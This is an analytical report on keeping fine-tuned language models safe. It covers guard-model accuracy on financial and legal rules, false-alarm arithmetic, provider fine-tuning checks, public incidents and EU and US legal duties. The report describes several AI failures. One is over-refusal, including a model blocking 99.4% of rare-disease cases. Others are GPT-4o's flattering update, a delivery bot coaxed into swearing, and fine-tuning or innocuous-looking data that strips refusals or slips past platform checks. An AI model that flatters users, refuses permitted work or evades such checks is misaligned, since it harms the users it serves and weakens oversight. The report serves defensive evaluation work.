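Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, refused 17.4% of one set of medical exam questions and 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* that all the refusals on the rare-disease cases consisted of empty text with a refusal code. This suggests that a block outside the model caused them. If so, teaching the model better medical rules would not prevent them.

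Making a model safer often makes it less useful, but not always. Across 72 models controlling a simulated care robot, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found no correlation between violating medical ethics and refusing harmless instructions, whereas Cui and colleagues had found a strong link on general prompts. *BioTIER* (2026) describes a dataset called FalseReject, and training on its reasoning examples reduced wrongful refusals without making models less safe.

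### Where the training stops

After its training, Bolt still failed to decline 41% of profiling requests (about 107 of the 260), which is too often for a lender or employer to rely on it. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes a diagnostic assistant for clinics with few resources, argues that rules that must always hold should be enforced by ordinary code that checks each request before the model sees it. The assistant's developers expect that a small fine-tuned model would answer questions about antibiotic doses for newborns, so their code blocks all such questions. The code made no errors on 21 test questions, but only nine of those called for a refusal.

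When rules change, a company can edit a policy in a prompt within minutes, but a policy trained into the weights requires more training. PolicyAlign needs only about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, so compute is not the main obstacle. But Wu and colleagues leave replacing one policy with another, and handling conflicts between policies, to future work. A model might keep refusing something that a new rule allows.

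Harms with no written rule are harder still to prevent, because PolicyAlign trains only on violations of the policy it is given. Medical ethics requires competent care but does not list the right dose of every drug, so this training does not directly protect against a confident error when answering an innocent question. A code may also omit the rule that matters most to a particular company. The duties that Wu and colleagues list from the CFA Institute's code cover market manipulation, conflicts of interest and suitable investments, but not the use of sex or religion in loan decisions.

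It is unclear how far the training carries over to new cases. Bolt's 54% in two new areas is encouraging, but those requests involve the same kind of violation and come from the same test designer. PolicyAlign's trials used single questions, not conversations. A company could check by having its compliance staff write new pairs of forbidden and lawful requests, including some about rules absent from the training.

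## Tests of filters and of the checks on fine-tuning platforms

A company can enforce a new rule without retraining its model by putting filters around it. The usual arrangement has four steps:

1. A guard model reads the customer's prompt and labels it safe or unsafe, often with a category such as violence or fraud.
2. If the prompt passes, the customised model writes a reply.
3. A guard model reads the reply, usually together with the prompt.
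4. The company's policy determines what happens to anything the guard flags. The system might block it, rewrite it, add a disclaimer or send it to a member of staff.

The guard has its own weights, so fine-tuning the main model leaves it unchanged. Its accuracy can still change because the replies it classifies are now written in a different style, as probably happened with the Korean replies of the fine-tuned Tiny Aya. A company therefore needs to retest its guard on the customised model's replies.

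That test needs a judge other than the filter. If a telecom company filtered replies with Llama Guard 3 and then used Llama Guard 3 as its safety judge, it would find almost no harmful replies, however many the filter had missed.

### General guards on financial questions

Guard models mostly learn general categories of harm, but banks and brokers have other rules to follow. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, measured this gap at the financial data company Bloomberg. They drew up a list of risks for investment firms and their technology suppliers. Testers then tried to provoke violations from several financial question-answering systems, and annotators labelled 5,898 of the 10,400 prompts and 772 of the 7,340 replies as unsafe.

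The team ran four guards on this material: two versions of Llama Guard, NVIDIA's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each of three of these guards flagged, whatever category it named. The last column shows ShieldGemma's results after the team added the financial rules to its instructions.

| Risk | Llama Guard 3 | AEGIS | ShieldGemma | ShieldGemma with financial rules |
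|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 14% | 4% | 1% | 24% |
| Personal information | 41% | 6% | 0% | 41% |
| Investment advice and transactions | 32% | 5% | 0% | 73% |
| Financial misconduct | 37% | 43% | 16% | 55% |
| Defamation | 5% | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Violence, weapons, self-harm and similar | 26% | 46% | 40% | 42% |
| All unsafe prompts | 22% | 17% | 10% | 35% |

The original Llama Guard caught only 7% of unsafe prompts. Almost every guard missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the American stock market. None caught a request for documents showing how to leave a breach of environmental or social standards out of a quarterly disclosure.

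Some of these misses occurred because general guards and regulated firms follow different rules. A general guard is not meant to flag a question about buying a fund, whereas a regulated firm may have to control how its software answers one. But the guards also did poorly on violence, weapons and self-harm, which their developers had designed them to detect.

Llama Guard 3 did even worse on replies than on prompts. With its standard instructions, it caught 12% of the unsafe replies, and more than half of the replies it flagged were safe. If its errors on prompts and replies were independent, checking both would stop 1 − (0.78 × 0.88) = 31% of exchanges in which the prompt and the reply were both unsafe. The real figure is probably lower, since a guard that misses a subject in the prompt is likely to miss it in the reply.

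### Nineteen guards on the rules of other professions

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested more guards on more professions in *POLY-GUARD*. Their benchmark appears to be a renamed version of GUARDSET-X, which Wu and colleagues used to test PolicyAlign. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 policy documents, including the rules of bar associations and guidance from financial regulators. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics. The benchmark covers eight fields, including finance, law, human resources and education, but not medicine.

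The main results give the share of harmful examples that each guard caught, $d$, and its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms. Since the benchmark has about as many harmless examples as harmful ones, the share of harmless examples that the guard flagged is roughly

$$f = \frac{2d}{F_1} - 1 - d$$

The false alarm rates in the table come from this formula. They are approximate, especially if the published F1 scores are averages over several categories.

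| Guard | Finance: harmful caught | Finance: false alarms | Law: harmful caught | Law: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Granite Guardian 3B | 86% | 4% | 74% | 11% |
| WildGuard | 77% | 1% | 64% | 3% |
| LLM Guard, running on GPT-4o | 76% | under 1% | 56% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 61% | 47% | 66% | 67% |
| Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails | 53% | 12% | 33% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 49% | 49% | 49% | 73% |
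| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 9% | under 2% | 5% | under 5% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 0% | not calculable | 0.3% | not calculable |

Llama Guard 3 did no better than chance on POLY-GUARD's finance examples, flagging harmless ones about as often as harmful ones. Yet it flagged only 0.2% of 649 ordinary business questions in the Bloomberg study. POLY-GUARD's harmless examples were deliberately kept close to forbidden subjects, which probably explains most of the difference. A bank's fraud investigators might therefore see many more false alarms than its retail customers.

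Granite Guardian and WildGuard, which Bloomberg did not test, did much better, so general guards may suit finance better than the Bloomberg results suggest. But a model that writes an example to break a particular rule may make the violation unusually obvious, whereas Bloomberg's prompts came from people using real systems. Both studies date from 2025, so a company choosing a guard now should test current versions on its own prompts.

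Azure Content Safety's result is easier to explain, because it mainly looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a polite request to forge evidence contains none of these. Advertised detection rates can mislead for the same reason. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that Bedrock Guardrails blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content. In POLY-GUARD, the filter caught 80% of harmful cybersecurity examples but only 33% of legal ones. Customers can adjust its thresholds, so other settings might give different results.

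Newer or larger guard models do not always perform better. Kang and colleagues tested four generations of Llama Guard on Instagram's rules, and the average F1 score rose from 0.29 to 0.61, but the score on hate speech fell from 0.78 to 0.73 between the third generation and the fourth. Granite Guardian's 3-billion-parameter version also outperformed the 5-billion one in finance and law.

Most guards did better on conversations than on single statements or instructions. Of the 14 guards that worked well enough to compare, 12 had a higher F1 score on conversations about code and 13 on conversations about cybersecurity. Giving the guard the earlier turns as well as the latest message may therefore improve its accuracy.

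### Guards that accept a written policy

Some guard models are given the company's policy in their instructions, so the company can change a rule without retraining the model. AWS's *Prompting Amazon Nova 2 for content moderation* (2026) recommends this approach for Amazon's general-purpose Nova 2 models because every organisation defines its own policies.

A guard model may take a policy as input but not apply it well. Llama Guard, AEGIS and ShieldGemma all take a list of forbidden categories in their instructions, and Gehrmann and colleagues rewrote those lists to cover finance.

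| Guard | Unsafe prompts caught, standard rules | With financial rules | Ordinary business questions flagged, standard rules | With financial rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

The financial rules made the original Llama Guard less sensitive and hardly helped Llama Guard 3. ShieldGemma caught more violations but also flagged a third of the ordinary questions. Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had tied each guard to its original categories. A general-purpose model might follow a new policy more faithfully because it hasn't been trained on a fixed list of categories. A company can test how well a model follows a new policy by running the same prompts under the old and new policies, including harmless questions that mention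 the newly forbidden subject.

### Why most blocked exchanges may be harmless

Even an accurate guard makes many mistakes when harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose that 1 exchange in 1,000 is harmful and that a guard catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 exchanges, it would block 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 blocked exchanges, or about 8%, would be harmful. In general, the share is

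$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. Gehrmann and colleagues give a starker example. If 1 query in 10,000 is malicious and the false alarm rate is 1%, even a guard that catches every malicious query blocks about 100 harmless ones for each.

The next table applies Bloomberg's measured rates to 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. It assumes that customers' harmful prompts are as hard to detect as the testers' were.

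| Guard | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical guard (90% and 1%) | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3, standard rules | 22 | 200 | 10% |
| AEGIS, standard rules | 17 | 500 | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3, financial rules | 23 | 5,195 | 0.4% |
| ShieldGemma, financial rules | 35 | 32,767 | 0.1% |

The share of blocks that are correct is, on its own, a poor basis for choosing a guard. Llama Guard 3 scores slightly higher on this measure than the hypothetical guard, but it lets through 78 harmful prompts, while the hypothetical guard lets through 10.

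For half of its blocks to be correct, the hypothetical guard would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. Bloomberg's 649 ordinary questions are too few to confirm a rate that low, because a guard that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true rate of almost 0.5%. A company would need to test about 3,300 harmless questions and get no false alarms to show that the rate was below 0.09%.

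Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a filter checks every prompt and reply, a ten-turn conversation has 20 checks. At a false alarm rate of 1% per check, about 18% of harmless conversations would be interrupted at least once if the errors were independent. In practice, the errors would probably affect fewer customers repeatedly, because people who ask about a sensitive subject tend to keep discussing it.

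When 92% of flags are wrong, automatically suspending customers' accounts would punish mostly innocent people. Human review is more practical, since checking the hypothetical guard's 1,089 flags at two minutes each would take about 36 hours. Gehrmann and colleagues suggest varying the response with the risk. A system that summarises companies could add a disclaimer when someone asks about a firm's history of child labour, and block attempts to obtain inside information.

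### What happens when a company fine-tunes its guard

Developers may want to fine-tune a guard that handles the company's rules badly, but this exposes it to the same risk as the main model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues trained three guards on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and classified the replies by keyword.

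| Guard | Refused before | Refused after | Refused after protected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Granite Guardian went from 17 refusals to none, a drop too large to be explained by chance. None of its replies after training counted as compliance, so the drop does not show that the guard began approving harmful prompts. Hossain and colleagues describe the output as incoherent, and the model's internal activations had become almost identical for harmful and harmless prompts. The training may have broken the model altogether, in which case a simple test of whether it still produced valid labels would have caught the problem.

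Counting refusals is also an odd way to test a guard, whose job is to produce a label. Llama Guard 3 refused only one of the 20 prompts before extra training, and the keywords could not classify 18 of its other replies. It usually answers "safe" or "unsafe", which a list of refusal phrases would probably miss. The apparent improvement from one refusal to three therefore means little. A better test would count how many harmful and harmless prompts each guard labelled correctly before and after training.

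The choice of training data also limits how widely the result applies. A company adapting a guard would normally train it on prompts labelled safe or unsafe, not on general instructions like Alpaca's. The study shows that fine-tuning on harmless data can ruin a guard, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with the kind of data a company would normally use.

Hossain and colleagues' protected training adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

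$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\left\lVert \hat F_\ell \odot U_\ell\,(h_\ell-h_\ell^{0})\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_\ell$ and $h_\ell^{0}$ are the activations at layer $\ell$ in the new and original guards, and the full calculation averages them over a set of test prompts. The matrix $U_\ell$ picks out directions that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts, and $\hat F_\ell$ gives some of those directions more weight. The strength $\lambda$ rises when the task and the penalty pull the weights in opposite directions. The method restored most of Granite Guardian's refusals, but the test used 20 prompts, so the true refusal rate after repair could be between about 51% and 91%. The penalty relied on 38 distinct harmful prompts, and the paper does not say whether any were also in the test.

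### What OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google check

A company that fine-tunes a model through a provider may get some of this screening automatically. The provider can check the uploaded examples, the finished model and its traffic once it is in use.

OpenAI tests every model after fine-tuning in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, illicit acts and advice that breaks its policies. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company blocks a model if too many examples in any category fail, and tells the customer which categories failed. The guide does not give the thresholds. It advises customers to run their own tests as well.

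Customers' accounts suggest that OpenAI screens uploaded data too. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complains that the company rejected a training file as unsafe without explaining why. In another post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a dataset which had once produced an acceptable model later produced one that failed the safety evaluations, with the same settings and random seed. A reply says that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. These are individual complaints, but the second shows why a customer cannot assume that a dataset which passed once will pass again.

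OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it in July. The service closes to the remaining customers in January 2027. After that, customers whose base model is retired will be unable to repeat the training on its successor at OpenAI. OpenAI also scheduled its testing platform, Evals, to shut down on November 30, 2026, and directs users to another tool, Promptfoo.

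The 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4-class models, describes checks at all three stages. Before training, Microsoft screens the examples for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful replies are too frequent. The customer learns which categories failed but cannot change the thresholds, and Microsoft stores only the final verdict. Once the model is in use, Microsoft applies default filters, which customers can configure for each deployment.

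The data check can block safety work. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) describes a rejected dataset whose violent examples were essential for training a classifier. Ayala's organisation had permission to change the filters on live traffic, but the training job still failed. A company might have the same trouble if it tries to add harmful questions paired with refusals to its training data, which is one of the more effective remedies.

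In May 2026, Microsoft still offered fine-tuning for several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1, and for open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 70B, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*. Customers who pause the training of an OpenAI model can deploy the partly trained version only after safety evaluations.

**Amazon Web Services (AWS)** says it may run automated classifiers on live prompts and replies, including those of models that customers have fine-tuned on its Bedrock platform. In April 2026 its documentation ruled out human review. By August, the European Sovereign Cloud edition of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said AWS might store or review prompts and replies in limited circumstances. A hospital would need to know which terms apply in its region. AWS's *Model customization access and security* still documented fine-tuning jobs in April 2026.

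Amazon Web Services also warns that safety mechanisms cannot distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate business need, so police analysts reading threats or health workers processing crisis notes may have requests refused.

Google still offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models in May 2026, according to the software company Tessl. Before relying on the service, a customer should ask Google what it checks at each stage and which results it will share.

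Passing a provider's check is weaker evidence of safety than a comparison with the original model. A fine-tuned model could become much more harmful and still stay within the threshold. The check may also leave out the behaviour that matters most to the customer. For example, Microsoft's four categories do not cover unsafe doses or breaches of confidentiality. Goel and colleagues could use fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini whose judgment about private information had clearly deteriorated, so no platform check had blocked them. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that harmless-looking training data can also defeat such checks.

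### Running open weights without a provider

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to supply all these checks itself. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a maker can release filters with its weights, but whoever runs the model can switch them off. Nobody monitors all the copies centrally. If the maker discovers a fault, it cannot withdraw or repair copies that other organisations have already downloaded.

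A hospital that runs its own model has to choose a guard model, set its thresholds, store flagged exchanges securely and assign staff to review them. If the hospital's software bypasses the guard, no provider will notice. The hospital also has to watch for newly discovered faults in both models and install corrected versions.

In return, the hospital can see and control the whole system. It can keep the guard at a fixed version, so that a change in test results reflects a change in its own model or prompts. It can measure false alarms on real questions from its staff, and train on harmful questions paired with refusals without a provider rejecting the file. Hosted services save work, but the hospital would still have to write its own tests for medical harm.

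## Incident reports, company guidance and legal duties

When a customised model fails in use, the public often learns of it from a customer's screenshot. A genuine screenshot proves that the failure happened, but it seldom shows whether the weights, the instructions, the added documents or a filter caused it. Outsiders can't work out a failure rate from it either, because they don't know how many similar conversations went well. People also tend to share failures that are funny or shocking. An assistant that politely quotes the wrong mortgage penalty may harm more customers than one that swears, but few of them would post the exchange.

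### What went wrong in five public failures

Lee Luda was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Its developer, Scatter Lab, withdrew it in January 2021, about three weeks after launch, because it had produced hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Scatter Lab had built it from billions of private messages, and South Korea's privacy regulator later fined the company for misusing them. According to the regulator, Luda selected its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. A hateful reply could therefore have been a verbatim copy of a real person's message. The case is a good reason to screen chat logs, but it provides no evidence about whether customisation weakens a model's refusals, since Luda did not start from an aligned model.

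In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States withdrew its chatbot Tessa, which had advised users to cut 500 to 1,000 calories a day. Researchers had designed Tessa to give pre-written replies. Cass, the company that ran it, had since added generative AI, and Cass and the association disagreed about whether the association had accepted this change. Advice to cut calories is common in weight-loss programmes but dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. A toxicity classifier would not flag such advice, and a standard refusal test would be unlikely to include a question that prompts it.

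The delivery firm DPD had a milder failure in January 2024, when a British customer persuaded its support bot to swear and write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the service. It did not explain what the update had changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or the software around it.

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. According to xAI, a code update had restored old instructions for 16 hours, including one about not being afraid to offend "politically correct" people. The company said the underlying model had not changed, so by its account the failure came from customisation through instructions alone.

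The other explanation came from OpenAI, which in April had released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update combined several changes that each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. The model did well on standard tests, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. Of the five cases, this is the closest to safety drift from well-meant training, though OpenAI was training its own model and the data did not come from a specialist field.

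None of the five cases has been traced to fine-tuning on harmless domain data. Such a case may exist elsewhere, and a company that had one might not recognise it. To check, the company would have to replay the failed conversation with the same instructions, documents and settings, using both the customised weights and the original ones. It would need to do this many times with each, because replies vary by chance. If the customised model gave the harmful answer in 12 of 20 replays and the original in one of 20, the extra training would be the likely cause. If both gave it equally often, the company would next check the instructions and documents. The test is impossible if the company has not kept the conversation or if a provider has retired the original model.

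### How many companies retest

None of the studies discussed so far measures how many companies fine-tune language models, or how many test safety again afterwards. In 2024 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed American companies and reported that 9% of the models those companies used were fine-tuned. That figure is old, comes from an investor in AI companies and does not show how many companies repeat safety tests.

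The other evidence is indirect. Maor (2026) warns in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopt open-weight models without addressing the risks. Neither Kasisto nor the developers of the twelve community models in the toxicity comparison published results on harmful prompts. Retesting may therefore be uncommon, but companies can test a model without publishing the results, so any figure for the share of companies that retest would be guesswork.

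### The NVIDIA and Microsoft guidance

In October 2026, NVIDIA and Microsoft published *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise* for companies that run downloaded models themselves. It groups 30 types of risk into five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias (Markovic, 2026, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*).

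A general refusal benchmark covers only part of this list. The booking-support models that leaked customers' details would come under data protection, and the lending assistant that cited religion in its loan decisions would come under bias. Interaction includes overreliance, where people trust an answer they should question. In a test by Scale AI, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning flagged a missing fact 86% of the time when it reasoned before answering, but only 37% when it did not.

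The guidance warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without affecting its performance on tasks, which agrees with many of the experiments. It also tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning that they should confirm where a file came from before they test what it does. The usual tool is a cryptographic signature:

1. The publisher calculates a short fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a secret key.
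2. The company recalculates the fingerprint from its own copy.
3. The company uses the publisher's public key to check that the signed fingerprint matches.

Changing a single weight changes a model's fingerprint. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an unresolved risk. Behavioural tests can't replace a signature, because someone could plant a fault that appears only in response to a trigger the testers never try.

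A company that fine-tunes all of a model's weights can no longer rely on the maker's signature, because the changed file doesn't match it. The company would have to sign its own version and record the parent model, the training data and the settings. Such a record would have shown which version of Llama the models in Cisco's audit came from. LoRA makes signing easier because the company can leave the maker's file unchanged and sign the small adapter separately. A valid signature is not evidence that a model is safe, and a telecom model that answers most harmful requests could still have one.

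NVIDIA announced a companion suite called Model Risk Bench on December 1, 2026. According to IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026), a Chinese news report, the suite combines risk definitions, tests and training methods. A company tests a model, trains it to correct the weaknesses and tests it again. Cisco contributed tools for code security, personal information, provenance and content safety. The research company Goodfire is working with NVIDIA on monitors that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's activations.

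Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) adds that some of the risks had no public test, so Scale built new tests for its Nemotron trials. The suite is too new for anyone to know whether good scores predict fewer failures in use. Independent results would be especially valuable because NVIDIA makes some of the models that companies will test with the suite, and Cisco sells testing products.

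### The EU's compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. The rules for models apply to the *provider*, which for Gemma is Google. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm.

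In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission gives a rule of thumb for what counts as significant: the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. A common estimate of training computation is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens processed, and $C$ counts basic arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Each token takes about two operations per weight to process and about four more to calculate the weight changes. LoRA skips part of the second step, so the formula overstates its computation.

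Kasisto's banking assistant, a LoRA-trained version of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, shows how far such training falls below the threshold.

| Quantity | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's training | 12 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 4 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Kasisto's LoRA training | 143 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |

Kasisto used about 1/28,000 of the threshold amount. At the same price per token, reaching the threshold would have cost about $50 million instead of $1,800. Even continued pre-training on 10 billion tokens of banking text would have used 1/400 of the threshold amount.

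Some model makers do not publish enough information for this calculation. If the company cannot estimate the original computation either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. Kasisto's training would still be less than 1/3,000 of the lower threshold.

However, the amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its safety behaviour changes. Training on 100 Alpaca examples made one Llama model answer most harmful requests, and it took far less computation than Kasisto's training. A change of this kind might meet the general test of significance, which *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes as a case-by-case assessment. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits provider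 status for modifiers to exceptional circumstances, specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. A company below the threshold therefore seems unlikely to acquire a model provider's duties, even if its model refuses far fewer harmful requests than before.

A company above the threshold would have duties only for its own modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on model providers since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

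### Duties that do not depend on computation

The Act's rules for systems depend on what the company uses the model for. Assessing a person's creditworthiness and screening job applicants count as high-risk uses. A bank that adapted a general-purpose assistant to score loan applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system even if it did very little training, or none. Its duties would include managing risks, documenting the system, testing its accuracy and arranging human oversight. An assistant that only explains opening hours would not normally be high-risk.

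These duties are not yet in force for most such systems. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the new deadline for most high-risk uses is December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025; timeline updated October 2026).

The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, then puts it on the market or into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability for injury and certain other damage. Where safety law sets no test for a substantial modification, one consideration is whether the change creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This is a much better way to assess safety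 drift than counting arithmetic operations, though courts have yet to decide how it applies to a fine-tuned model.

Companies can also be liable for a failure whose technical cause is unknown. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on the airline's website gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Air Canada had not explained how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear from the decision whether it used a language model.

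A company that runs its own model may have to bear such costs alone. Providers of hosted models sometimes promise to cover certain legal claims against their customers. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the American law firm Cooley, warns that companies running open-weight models may have no such promise for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. It advises them to check that the licence permits fine-tuning and to investigate the history of any model that someone else has modified.

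American medical device law has a more concrete rule about modifications. If a change to a device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer normally needs a new clearance before selling the changed version. Since 2022, the law has let manufacturers get approval for a plan of future changes. The plan describes each intended change, how it will be made and tested, and its risks. A manufacturer could use such a plan to retrain a diagnostic model on data from new hospitals, if every version passed the tests in the plan. The rule applies only to software that legally counts as a medical device, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model to draft appointment letters would probably have no duty under it to retest the model.
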